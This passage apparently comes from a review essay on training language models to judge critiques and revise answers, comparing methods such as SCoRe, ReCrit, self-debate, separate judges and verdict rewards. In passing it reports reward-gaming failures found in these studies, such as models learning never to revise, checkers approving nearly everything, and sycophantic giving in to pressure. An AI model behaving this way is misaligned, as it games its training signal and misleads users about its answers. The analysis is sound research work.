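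A stated verdict can also come too early, because a model sometimes has to attempt the revision to find out whether a complaint is right. *ReCrit* includes a conversation in which the model ranked five chemicals by reactivity and a user asked it to verify its reasoning. The model redid the ranking, changed its answer from option C to option B, and only then wrote that its initial answer had been incorrect. The model could give its reasons before the verdict, but those reasons would then amount to a second solution, and the verdict would only report its result. The results of Ma and colleagues also support rewarding only the final answer, since rewarding their models' checks made the verdicts more accurate without producing better answers.

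### Rewarding a second attempt

Most later outcome rewards for revision derive from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Its method, SCoRe, trains a model to make two attempts at a problem. Between the attempts, the model receives a fixed instruction to correct any error there might be in its solution. The model therefore checks its own work, with no outside critic. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of 500 mathematics problems on the first attempt and 41.4 percent on the second. Its flip rate was 30 percent and its recovery rate about 10 percent.

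Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to reward the model when its second answer is right. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not improve because the model learned to leave its answer alone. On the training problems, giving the best possible first answer and repeating it earns as much reward as learning to correct mistakes, but only the second strategy carries over to new problems. Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect. After training on pairs of wrong and right answers, plus examples in which a right answer stays right, the model's second attempts were exactly as accurate as its first. It neither corrected any wrong answers nor changed any right answers to wrong ones.

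SCoRe avoids this collapse in two stages. In the first, it rewards only the second attempt and penalises first attempts that drift from the original model's, so there are still mistakes to fix. In the second, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is positive for a correction, negative for a flip and otherwise zero. After training, the model solved 60.0 percent of the problems on the first attempt and 64.4 percent on the second. The flip rate fell to 2.3 percent and the recovery rate rose to 14.5 percent. Without the bonus, second-attempt accuracy was 62.6 percent, and without the first stage it was 61.4 percent.

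With the bonus, the best threshold for revising is the same as under plain accuracy, because a right second answer earns 1 + α more than a wrong one whether the first answer was right or wrong. The total reward for both attempts is (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, and Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. A wrong answer followed by a right one then earns more than two right answers. The model did not appear to exploit this, since its first-attempt accuracy rose.

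### Four transitions, four rewards

*ReCrit* keeps the two attempts and the outcome reward but sets a separate amount for each transition.

| Draft | Final answer | Name in the paper | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

The largest rewards and penalties are for revisions that turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The researchers kept the penalty for staying wrong small because in many such cases the question is just too hard for the model, and a large penalty might teach it to change answers blindly.

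Between its draft and its final answer, the model receives a message chosen at random from templates that oppose the draft, support it or neutrally ask for verification. If every message opposed the draft, the model could learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized. The templates contain no information about the subject, so the model has to rely on its own judgment of the draft.

The weights imply a decision rule, which the paper doesn't work out. With p again the probability that the draft is right and k the chance that a revision fixes a wrong one, and if changing a right draft always spoils it, the expected rewards are

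keeping the draft: 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p)

changing it: −p + (1 − p)(1.1k − 0.1)

Keeping the draft earns more on average when 1.6p is greater than 1.1k(1 − p), or when p/(1 − p) exceeds 0.6875k. With k = 0.5, the threshold is p = 0.26, compared with one third for plain accuracy. If a model is 30 percent confident in its draft, revising gives a right answer 35 percent of the time and keeping does so 30 percent of the time, so revising is more accurate. Under the four rewards, however, keeping earns 0.11 on average and revising earns 0.015. The reward therefore trains the model to be somewhat more cautious about revising than accuracy requires, and the model's judgment shows only in whether it keeps or revises its draft.

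The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on questions that GPT-5.4 wrote from passages of scientific papers and Gemini-3.1-Pro vetted. They tested the models on closed-form questions in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science. Average accuracy after the critique rose from 38.2 to 51.5 percent for the smaller model and from 45.4 to 55.6 percent for the larger. The next table shows each component's contribution in the larger model, with the paper's figures converted from shares of all questions to flip and recovery rates.

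| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 5.1% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 8.3% | 7.1% | 45.0% |
| Separate rewards for the four transitions | 7.3% | 13.9% | 50.1% |
| Tuned weights | 4.7% | 13.5% | 51.2% |
| More weight on the response to the critique | 3.6% | 15.2% | 53.0% |
| Separate model that picks the final answer | 9.8% | 25.4% | 55.6% |

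Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answer slightly more often in both directions, so accuracy did not change. Separate rewards for the transitions nearly doubled the recovery rate. The last row adds a second trained model of the same size, which reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. This raises accuracy but nearly triples the flip rate, so the full system abandons correct drafts more often than the untrained model. The fairer figure for the reward alone is therefore 53.0 percent.

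The size of the improvement from the four rewards is hard to explain. For any given draft, they rank a right final answer above a wrong one, just as plain accuracy does. The only difference is that the gap between the two rewards is 1.6 when the draft is right and 1.1 when it is wrong. The researchers attribute the improvement to the training method, which compares several responses to the same question. When all of them end right or all end wrong, a plain reward provides nothing to learn from. Four different rewards leave more differences to learn from, but some of those differences come from the drafts and are noise. For example, a response that repairs a wrong draft scores 0.4 more than one that keeps a right draft, although both did the right thing. The experiments show that the four rewards worked better in this setting, but they don't establish why.

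Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5 to 5.1 percent of questions. At 0.4, flips increased, as the rule predicts, because a larger penalty makes revising more attractive. But corrections fell sharply, which the rule does not predict.

### Pressure and evidence

A critique can contain evidence, pressure or both. A doctor who explains how the body processes a drug gives the model evidence, while one who says "as a doctor, I think you should agree with me" only applies pressure. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that separates resistance to pressure from responsiveness to evidence, again without asking the model for a verdict on the critique. The reward compares the model's answer with the answer given to the same evidence without pressure, rather than with the correct answer, so it isn't strictly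 an outcome-only reward. This means it works for questions of opinion, but it can also reward a model for standing by a mistake.

The researchers built 800 groups of prompts, each around one question, such as whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. Each group has two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. A model answered the question with each passage, without pressure, and the researchers kept the group only if the two answers contradicted each other. They then combined each passage with three speakers of rising authority who all assert the same opinion. For the basic income question, these are a student, an experienced economist and a Nobel laureate. The evidence contradicts the speaker in three of the six prompts.

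A small language model estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The reward uses these estimates in five terms.

| Term | What it measures | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | One minus the probability that the answer contradicts the unpressured answer to the same evidence | Giving in to the speaker |
| Context fidelity | Probability that the unpressured answer to the same evidence implies the new answer | Ignoring the evidence |
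| Position consistency | Probability of implication minus probability of contradiction, only when the evidence is against the speaker | Vague answers that take no side |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | Whether the answer hedges, plus the probability that the speaker's opinion implies it | Polite agreement |
| Factual correctness | Same formula as context fidelity, only for mathematics and physics | Factual errors |

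A model that always gives the same answer can't score well on the first term, because the answer it has to match changes with the evidence. The agreement penalty is cruder because it also applies when the evidence supports the speaker, so it reduces the reward for a correct answer in half of the prompts.

When Mohsin and colleagues removed one reward term at a time, the corresponding metric usually worsened most. Removing the pressure resistance term, for example, raised the measured drift between answers under low and high pressure from 0.031 to 0.155. These metrics rely on the same small model as the reward, and the paper defines two of them differently in its main text and its appendix. SycophancyEval, an independent benchmark, provides better evidence. When a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the hint 69 to 80 percent of the time before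 training and 53 to 64 percent after. Training included no such prompts, so some of the resistance transferred, although the models still followed most of the hints.

The benchmark's "Are you sure?" test has little room for improvement, since the untrained models gave in at most 6 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B never gave in, although it often did in Aamir and Bin Adil's tests. The tests must differ in their questions, wording or scoring, so the low rates here are weak evidence of how models respond to objections in general. Mohsin and colleagues also report that training against displays of authority did not improve results on tests in which the model has to challenge a false premise or a moral framing.

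### Learning from self-debate

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's solutions and answer again. Each copy has to decide whether those solutions justify changing its answer. Unlike the templates in *ReCrit*, the solutions contain specific claims that a model can check.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for why debate by itself may not help. An agent's belief can be represented as a tally of points spread over the possible answers. If 6 of its 10 points are on the right answer, it gives that answer with probability 0.6. It then reads four peers' answers and adds a point for each. If the peers are also right with probability 0.6, the right answer gains 2.4 points on average, so the expected tally is 8.4 out of 14, which is still 0.6. The belief may rise or fall in a particular debate, but its expected value doesn't change,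 a property that makes it a martingale. On this account, any gain comes from taking a majority vote at the end.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a "private critique" to this model in *Learning from Self-Debate*. After reading the peers, the agent also adds points according to its own assessment of their reasoning. This assessment is a hidden variable in the theory, so the agent need not state it. Suppose it is worth 2 points. If the agent divides them in proportion to its existing belief of 0.6, 1.2 go to the right answer and the belief doesn't change. If it recognises the better argument and gives the right answer 1.6, the tally becomes 10 out of 16 and the belief rises to 0.625. The game is then no longer fair, because the belief drifts toward the truth.

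Training is meant to produce this drift. The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and the program picks two. In the version that performed better, it picks one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. It presents one as the model's earlier answer and the other as a different agent's, in random order so that the model can't learn to prefer a position. The model then writes a new solution. Both the first solutions and the new one are rewarded +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

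When five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model trained only to solve problems alone took a vote, they were right on 54.2 percent of problems, averaged over four mathematics tests, and a round of debate lowered this to 53.6 percent. After self-debate training, the vote was right on 56.7 percent, and debate raised this to 61.6 percent. Without this training, a 4-billion-parameter model changed 3.3 percent of its answers from right to wrong and 5.3 percent from wrong to right. With it, the figures were 2.2 and 9.4 percent. The model therefore became better at judging when to switch, not just more or less willing to switch.

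The critiques improved too, although no reward depended on them. A language model graded the self-debate model's critiques at 3.7 out of 9, compared with 3.2 for those of the model trained alone. Their score for correctness rose from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3, which is still poor. According to the theory, the gains shrink with each further round, while the agents' answers become more alike and voting achieves less. In the experiments, accuracy on three of the four tests rose in the early rounds and then declined.

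### What the reward can't separate

When a draft is right and the critique is mistaken, a model that checks the critique and a model that rejects every critique unread can earn the same reward. Under the four rewards in *ReCrit*, each earns 0.6. The difference shows up only in the average over many questions, because the second model never corrects a wrong draft.

That average isn't always higher for the better judge. The model from the earlier accuracy calculation accepts 20 percent of invalid critiques and 70 percent of valid ones, and revises successfully half the time. If 46 percent of drafts are right, about the level in the 9-billion-parameter experiments, it earns 0.28 on average, while a model that never revises earns 0.22. If 80 percent of drafts are right, the judge still earns 0.28, but the model that never revises earns 0.46. The two earn the same reward when about 55 percent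 of drafts are right, and are equally accurate when 64 percent are. Between these values, the judge gives more right answers but earns less reward. Training could still find a more selective judge that beats both, but never revising is easier to learn, and the models of Kumar and colleagues came to do this under a plain outcome reward.

To save time, *ReCrit* stops waiting for responses once 75 percent of a batch has answered the critique. For the rest, it uses the draft as the final answer, so a correct draft earns 0.6 as a robust response even though the model has not answered the critique. This lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with waiting for every response, but stopping at 60 percent lowered it by almost three. Under a verdict reward, a response without a verdict would earn nothing.

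An outcome reward also can't distinguish between a model weighing a critique and solving the problem again. In another of the paper's examples, the model said that a molecule would produce three peaks in a carbon spectrum. The user asked it to check, without offering any argument or evidence, and it recounted and gave the right answer, five. This is good enough for users who only want the answer, and the case for outcome-only rewards holds wherever the model can find the right answer by itself. The case is weaker when the critique contains something the model couldn't have worked out alone, such as a test result or a fact about the user's situation.

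Of the four training methods, only self-debate trains a model on specific arguments about its answer. Before the model gives a new solution, Liu and colleagues' training prompt has it list the points of conflict, criticise them step by step, and either acknowledge that its previous answer was wrong or defend it. The reward depends only on the final answer, but the prompt calls for something close to a verdict. The results are therefore good evidence that a trainer doesn't need to reward a stated verdict, but much weaker evidence that the model doesn't need to state one.

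## The case for separating the judgment from the revision

With the self-debate prompt, a model must defend or withdraw its earlier answer, but nothing makes its new solution agree with that verdict. A model can write "the critique is mistaken" and then still change its answer, because the verdict is only text that precedes the revision. Some researchers therefore take a third position, that the revising model shouldn't make the final decision about whether a critique deserves a revision. They argue that a separate pass or a separate model should judge the critique, or that a program should enforce the verdict.

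### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one model writes its reasons, its verdict and its revision in a single output. Training can make the revision usually agree with the verdict, but it can't guarantee this.

In a second arrangement, a separate judge reads the question, the draft and the critique, and the author model receives its verdict. The judge may be another model or a fresh call to the same one. The author model can still ignore the verdict.

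In a third, a program acts on the verdict. If the verdict rejects the critique, the program returns the draft unrevised, much as *Double-Checker* stops when its model judges the previous answer correct. Either the author or a separate judge can write a binding verdict, so who writes the verdict and whether it binds are independent choices. If a critique makes several points, the program can start a new call with only the accepted ones, so the rejected points can't affect the revision. The author may still edit parts of the draft that the critique didn't mention.

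In the earlier accuracy formula, the verdict was binding, so the model never revised after rejecting a critique. Suppose the model does revise after a fraction u of its rejections. The rate of acting on invalid critiques then rises from a to a + (1 − a)u, and the rate of acting on valid ones from t to t + (1 − t)u. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of drafts were right, setting u to 0.3 raises a from 0.2 to 0.44 and t from 0.7 to 0.79. Final accuracy falls from 62 to 49 percent, which is below the 60 percent the model would get by never revising, even though its verdicts are as accurate as before.

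Failing to act on accepted feedback does less damage. If the author never revises after rejecting feedback but acts on only a third of the feedback it accepts, the gain over the drafts shrinks from 2 points to 0.7.

### A mark written after the answer

In *PEAR*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which five copies of a model answer a question and then debate for five rounds. In each round, every copy receives critiques from two others. Its prompt tells it to update its answer "using only critiques that identify a real error" in its reasoning, and to mark each critique ACCEPT or REJECT. The researchers prompted the models to judge critiques but did not train them to do so.

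The marks come too late to guide the revision. The prompt's reply template puts the new answer first, then a confidence score, then the reasoning, and finally the marks, with a one-sentence reason after each. A model that follows the template has already written its new answer, so it can use the marks only to report or rationalise its decision. A model that reasons privately before replying might weigh the critiques then, but the template doesn't require it to. Moving the reasons and marks to the top of the reply would at least let them affect the answer.

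The marks do affect later rounds. A program called the router decides who criticises whom and keeps an influence score for each agent. The new score is half the old score plus half the share of the agent's latest critiques that their recipients accepted. An agent that starts at zero and persuades everyone it criticises has a score of 0.5 after one round and 0.75 after two. The router tends to give high-scoring agents fewer recipients, so that one persuasive but mistaken agent can't steer the whole group. This also reduces the reach of agents whose critiques were accepted because they were right.

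The verdicts therefore constrain the routing but not the revision. If an agent marks a critique REJECT but adopts the critic's answer anyway, the router still records a rejection.

The system answered 70.1 percent of questions correctly, averaged over six models and four benchmarks, compared with 62.0 percent for a debate in which every agent criticises every other. In tests on three smaller models, removing the influence score lowered average accuracy from 65.7 to 60.3 percent, so the marks seem useful for routing. This is weak evidence that the marks are sound, because limiting the reach of persuasive agents could help even if many marks were wrong.

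### Judging in a pass of its own

Even when the verdict comes first, the model still has to answer and criticise in the same output. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, tested prompts that combine the two. They added one sentence, "Distinguish trick questions if needed", to each of eight existing prompting methods for GPT-3.5-Turbo. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell for all eight. The best method dropped from 89.4 to 27.7 percent. On a set of 50 reasoning questions with misleading premises, six methods got worse and two did not change.

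The size of these drops is uncertain. For six of the eight methods, the TruthfulQA scores without the added sentence come from earlier work by other researchers, so differences between the two sets of runs may explain part of the drop. Hou and colleagues ran the other two methods with and without the sentence, and their scores fell from 80.1 to 65.7 percent and from 85.8 to 59.9 percent. The sentence also implies that ordinary questions may be tricks, which could hurt performance wherever it appears.

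MetaCrit instead splits the work into four calls to the same model. The first writes an answer. The second, the monitor, reads the question and the answer and comments on whether the answer is adequate, without rewriting anything. The third criticises the answer in light of the monitor's comments, and the fourth writes the final answer. All four calls rely on prompting, not training, and there is no outside critic.

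Adding only the monitor to two of the eight methods raised their TruthfulQA accuracy from 70.4 to 77.6 percent and from 89.4 to 93.2 percent. The one-sentence instruction had lowered accuracy for both. This is the paper's best evidence for moving the criticism into a separate pass, although the monitor's instructions also require more than that sentence did. The full system reached 94.1 percent, and removing either the monitor or the third agent cut its accuracy to about 76 percent.

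The later calls can ignore the monitor's comments. To test whether they did, Hou and colleagues used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to compare how far the monitor's comments and the final answer each departed from the first answer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.46 on TruthfulQA and 0.75 on a test of social stereotypes, but close to zero on two tests of factual knowledge. The measure is crude, as the researchers acknowledge, but it suggests that a separate judge can influence the result on one kind of question and hardly affect it on another. They also advise switching off the third agent when the right answer is clear, and cite the stereotype test as support. But their own table reports higher accuracy on that test with the agent on (82.1 percent) than with it off (79.1 percent).

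*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses a separate agent to judge the critique, whereas the monitor judges an answer. A main agent writes code, a reviewer criticises it, and a third agent, the critic, checks whether each problem in the review is a real bug and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, and no agent edits the code until they agree. If the reviewer finds no fault and the critic agrees at once, the process stops and the code is left unchanged. All three agents are prompted copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

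Results on 105 programming problems count against the idea that separation is enough. The model solved 77 percent of them whether it had no review, criticised its own code or had a separate reviewer criticise it. With two independent reviewers, it solved 75 percent. Adding a critic to check the reviewers' criticism raised this to 87 percent, compared with 82 percent for an existing system with five agents. The lead over that system is only about five problems, but the ten-point gain over a single reviewer is more convincing, and it came from checking the criticism.

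The critic was also easily persuaded. On a benchmark of 100 real code changes, Qiu and Gill compared each system's review with the comments human reviewers had made. The reviewer and critic together scored 0.457 on a measure that combines missed problems with false alarms, worse than the 0.495 of a reviewer working alone. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic accepted the dismissal, so the bug was left out of the final review. In another, the critic endorsed most of the reviewer's vague concerns and added one of its own.

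Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, and they reduced it by changing the prompts. The critic now had to agree, disagree and cite specific code, or raise a doubt that it couldn't yet support. In reply to a doubt, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. They wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on unfamiliar code could be smaller.

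### A trained judge that stays fixed

The judges described so far are ordinary models following instructions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a judge, but for a different decision, namely which of a model's attempts the model should learn from.

A small 0.6-billion-parameter model shops in a simulated online store by day, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. Every night, a program fine-tunes the model on the attempts a judge accepted. When the model judged its own attempts, its score on held-out shopping tasks rose from about 13 out of 100 to 55 after a week, then fell to 27 by day 14. When the true outcome determined which attempts were accepted, the score reached 62 in a week and stayed there. The self-judging model learned from attempts it had wrongly approved, and each night's training also changed the judge.

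The separate judge is a second model of the same size. Kongsilp trained it beforehand on users' reactions from other conversations and kept its weights frozen while the shopping model learned. Its accuracy on a fixed set of reactions was 82.6 percent at the start and 82.8 percent two weeks later. Freezing the judge also prevents the shopping model from changing how it is judged.

This judge reads the user's request, what the user says and what the user does next, but never the work itself. It labels the user's reaction as approval, a complaint or unclear. The program trains on approved attempts and ignores those with unclear reactions. A complaint triggers one retry, and the program can train on the retry if the user approves of it. The label describes only what the user meant. A clear complaint counts as a complaint even if the user is mistaken, so the judge can't be used to decide whether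 a critique is valid.

Kongsilp built three versions.

- The first learned from the satisfaction labels of one dataset. It was slow but fairly steady with a simulated user who reacted plainly, and it accepted at most 7 lessons in two weeks. It also read thanks for a failed attempt as full praise.
- The second learned from reactions labelled by a larger model. Facing more realistic users, it read messages such as "thank you so much for trying to help me" as success. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training, having learned from one to three such failures each. The shopping model mostly stopped completing purchases.
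- The third first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result at all, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it read 1.0 percent of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8 percent for the second version.

With the third version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 for the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their lessons were still clean. Kongsilp attributes the decline to the strict judge letting through so few lessons. He also wrote the simulated shopper and designed the third version around its failures, so the third version's error rate may be higher with real users.

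### Accurate judgments that change nothing

A more accurate judge helps only if the author acts on its judgments. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured separately how accurate the judgments were and whether the author acted on them. (This is a different group from those behind *DeepCritic* and the second-order rollouts.) They gave 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems to teams of copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that they prompted but did not train.

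One team is a pipeline in which a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes the answer, and a reviewer either approves it for submission or sends it back with advice, which the executor can ignore. In the other team, three peers discuss one shared answer, and all must approve it before submission.

| | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
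| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer became right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, but the pipeline solved fewer problems. In one example, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

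At these rates, roughly 86 of every 100 warnings in the pipeline are justified and lead to 4 repairs, while the 14 false ones spoil at most 1 right answer. In the discussion, 64 are justified and lead to 18 repairs, while the 36 false ones spoil up to 10 right answers. The discussion therefore gains about 8 right answers and the pipeline about 3, even though the pipeline has the better reviewer. The two teams also differ in other ways, so how they handle critiques may not account for the whole gap in accuracy.

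The researchers then tried to fix this by requiring the executor to acknowledge each critique in words. The share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell from 33.6 to 17.5 percent, and final accuracy fell from 85.2 to 82.5 percent. The executor could satisfy the instruction by acknowledging the problem without changing its answer. This result comes from one prompt and an untrained model, but it suggests that training a model to write more accurate verdicts may not change its answers if nothing makes the revision follow the verdict.

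Acting on more critiques doesn't always improve accuracy, however. In another variant, Yang and colleagues put the reviewer's advice directly into the executor's working context. Accuracy rose to 86.3 percent, even though the answer changed after only 22.7 percent of useful critiques, fewer than in the original pipeline. They repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, on 835 problems. The pipeline acted on 9.2 percent of useful critiques and the discussion on 74.2 percent, but the pipeline solved 65.6 percent of the problems and the discussion 58.7 percent.

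### What binding and separation cost

If the verdict is binding, the model must follow it even when the judge is wrong. In the running example, the judge rejects 30 percent of valid critiques, which affects 12 of every 100 drafts. Revision would have corrected half of these, so the binding rule results in 6 fewer correct answers. It also prevents the model from changing the 48 correct drafts whose invalid critiques the judge rejected.

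Under the same assumptions, letting the author overrule rejections would help only if it overruled mistaken rejections more than eight times as often as correct ones. As a rough comparison, the executor in the pipeline changed its answer about four times as often after useful critiques as after false alarms. If only 20 percent of drafts were right, a ratio of 1.3 would be enough. Binding rejections therefore make most sense for models whose drafts are usually correct.

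Enforcing acceptance is harder, because a program can require a change but can't ensure that the change is good. In *Adversarial Review*, the prompt for the programming problems tells the author to address the review and doesn't offer the option of refusing. Qiu and Gill gave a coding agent a written version of the procedure and tested it on 500 real software issues. It solved 75.2 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the agent alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one failure, a reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, which had nothing to do with the issue. The critic did not object, the author added the function, and the patch failed the tests that a smaller patch had passed.

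A separate judge may also lack information that the author has. The critic's prompt for the programming problems contains the original request, the code and the review, but not the author's reasoning. Suppose the author knows from another file that a list can never be empty. A judge that hasn't seen the file may well accept the complaint that the code fails on an empty list, and if its verdict is binding, the author would have to make a needless edit. Giving the judge everything the author has read would fix this, but it would take more compute, and the judge might repeat the author's mistakes.

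Kongsilp found an extreme case when he moved his judge from the shop to a simulated customer-service desk. The customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they often didn't know whether the agent had changed their booking. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but in 80 percent of the attempts it approved, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

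## Whether rewarding the verdict adds anything

To test whether rewarding the verdict adds anything, researchers could give two copies of a model the same drafts and the same critiques from other agents. They would train one copy to state a verdict on the critiques before revising and the other to revise without one, then compare their final answers. Three searches of arXiv found no such trial, though one may exist in work published elsewhere.

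The closest experiments involve models that check their own drafts and critics that judge another model's drafts. Most change several things at once: whether the model writes a verdict, whether the verdict earns a reward, whether a program acts on the verdict, and how much the model may write before it answers.

### One check, three rewards

In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to alternate between solutions and checks within a single response, a method they call SPOC. In each check, the model explains any error in a sentence or two, then answers Yes or No on whether the previous solution is correct. It writes another solution after a No and stops after a Yes.

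In the reinforcement stage, the main reward ("Corr") gives a solution 1 if its answer is correct and a check 1 if its Yes or No is correct. Two alternative rewards ignore whether the check was correct and count solutions only when the response ends with a correct solution. The table gives each reward and the percentage of problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved on three mathematics tests after training with it.

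| Reward | What a check earns | 500 problems | 40 problems | 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 52.2 | 22.5 | 3.3 |
| Corr | 1 if the check is right | 61.0 | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| Last | Nothing | 59.8 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| All | 1 if the solution is right, whatever the check concludes | 58.4 | 35.0 | 6.7 |

Zhao and colleagues treat the solver and the checker as two players in a game. They argue that Corr has a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, both the solutions and the checks are right. Under the other two rewards, the checker gets the same amount whether it is right or wrong, so every checking strategy does equally well.

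The claim is true but adds little. Under Corr, the solver's reward doesn't depend on the checker, and the checker is rewarded for being right whatever the solver does. Each therefore does best by being right, so the equilibrium follows directly from giving correct messages a reward of 1. Its existence doesn't show that training reaches it.

The results differ less than the theory suggests. Across the 570 problems, the model solved 320 with Corr, 313 with Last and 308 with All, compared with 271 before training. Zhao and colleagues write that both alternatives do worse than Corr on two of the three tests. This is true for Last, but All does worse on only one test, ties on another and wins by one problem on the third. On the largest test, Corr leads Last by 1.2 points and All by 2.6. If the errors of two versions were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 points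 on 500 problems. The versions answer the same problems, so their errors overlap and the gap expected from chance is smaller, but the ablation is still weak evidence that rewarding the check helps.

The training method may also have reduced the difference. It samples several responses to each question, picks one whose last solution is right, and trains the model to imitate it, so the correctness of the final answer partly determines which response is picked under all three rewards. A second method, which learns from every response and penalises messages that score below average, gave much better results on another 8-billion-parameter model (87.2 percent against 77.6 on the largest test). Zhao and colleagues did not test that method without the reward for checks.

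Most of the gain came in the first attempt. With Corr, the 8-billion-parameter model got 59.0 percent right before any check and 61.0 percent after one round of checking. The larger models' checks caught few errors. On the largest test, the trained Llama-3.1-70B approved all 385 of its right answers, but also 100 of its 115 wrong ones. Its checks were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a checker that always wrote Yes. As the solver improves, approving everything earns nearly the full reward. Balancing right and wrong drafts, as in the second-order rollouts of Yang and colleagues, would remove this shortcut.

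### Keeping the verdict and removing its reward

Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, ran a cleaner test on Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. At each turn, the model writes a solution, a verdict on it and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the model calls the solution Correct with a confidence of at least 0.85, a program returns it. Otherwise, the program shows the model its previous solution and verdict and asks for another attempt, up to ten times.

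The verdict reward has four parts. It rewards confidence that matches the outcome, subtracts up to 0.8 for confidently calling a wrong answer Correct, adds 0.2 for calling a wrong answer Incorrect, and adds up to 0.3 for confidently calling a right answer Correct. When Chen and colleagues removed all four parts, the model still wrote verdicts and the program still acted on them. Average accuracy over seven mathematics tests fell from 56.3 to 52.8 percent, while the number of attempts stayed about the same (3.0 and 3.1 per question).

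This comparison is the closest to a direct measurement of what the reward adds. Three training runs of the full system with different random seeds varied by about 0.7 points, so a gap of 3.5 is probably real. However, the version without the reward seems to have been trained only once. The model was also judging its own answers, not critiques written by others.

The same experiments show that a badly balanced verdict reward can be worse than none. Removing only the bonus for confidently calling a right answer Correct lowered accuracy to 49.4 percent, below the 52.8 percent from removing the whole verdict reward. The part of the reward for matching confidence depends on the confidence figure, not the verdict. Without the bonus, writing Correct can therefore only lose points, while writing Incorrect loses none and earns 0.2 whenever the answer is wrong. The best strategy is then never to write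 Correct. The trained model did not go that far, but it stopped later, after 3.8 attempts on average, which gave it more chances to change right answers to wrong ones.

The verdict helped here because a program used it to choose which answer to return. When the program instead returned the answer from the same turn for every question, the fully trained model got at most 45.0 percent right, 11 points less than with its verdicts. On one test of school mathematics, the model gave a right answer at some point in ten turns on 92.5 percent of problems, but its tenth answer was right on only 73.6 percent. The verdicts recovered part of that loss, though they were far from reliable. The program stopped early on a wrong answer on 29.9 percent of all questions, and these cases account for about two thirds of the system's failures.

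### A verdict against no verdict

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, compared a model that judges its own answer with models that never state a verdict. Their model revises only if it judges its answer wrong. Each attempt and each check receives a reward of 1 if it is correct, and revisions receive a bonus for improving the answer, as in the method of Kumar and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, on 500 mathematics problems for the first two models and averaged over four tests for the third.

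| Model | Two attempts, no verdict | Kumar and colleagues' method, re-implemented | Rewarded verdict that decides whether to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.0 | 63.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.4 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.9 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Rewarding the verdict adds about one point to answer accuracy each time. The judgments improved far more. The smallest model's checks of its own answers were right 30.3 percent of the time before training and 81.7 percent after, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 47.5 to 90.7 percent. Some of this improvement is probably in format, since a score of 30 percent on a yes-or-no question suggests that the untrained model often gave no readable verdict. Even so, a very large gain in judging came with only a small gain in answers, and in *S²R* better judging came with none.

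Jiang and colleagues also trained a version that judged its answer and then revised it regardless of the verdict. Its second answers soon stopped differing from its first, as happened in the model with no verdict. It was still rewarded for judging, so practice at judging did not by itself keep the model correcting its mistakes. The model did keep correcting them when the verdict decided whether it revised.

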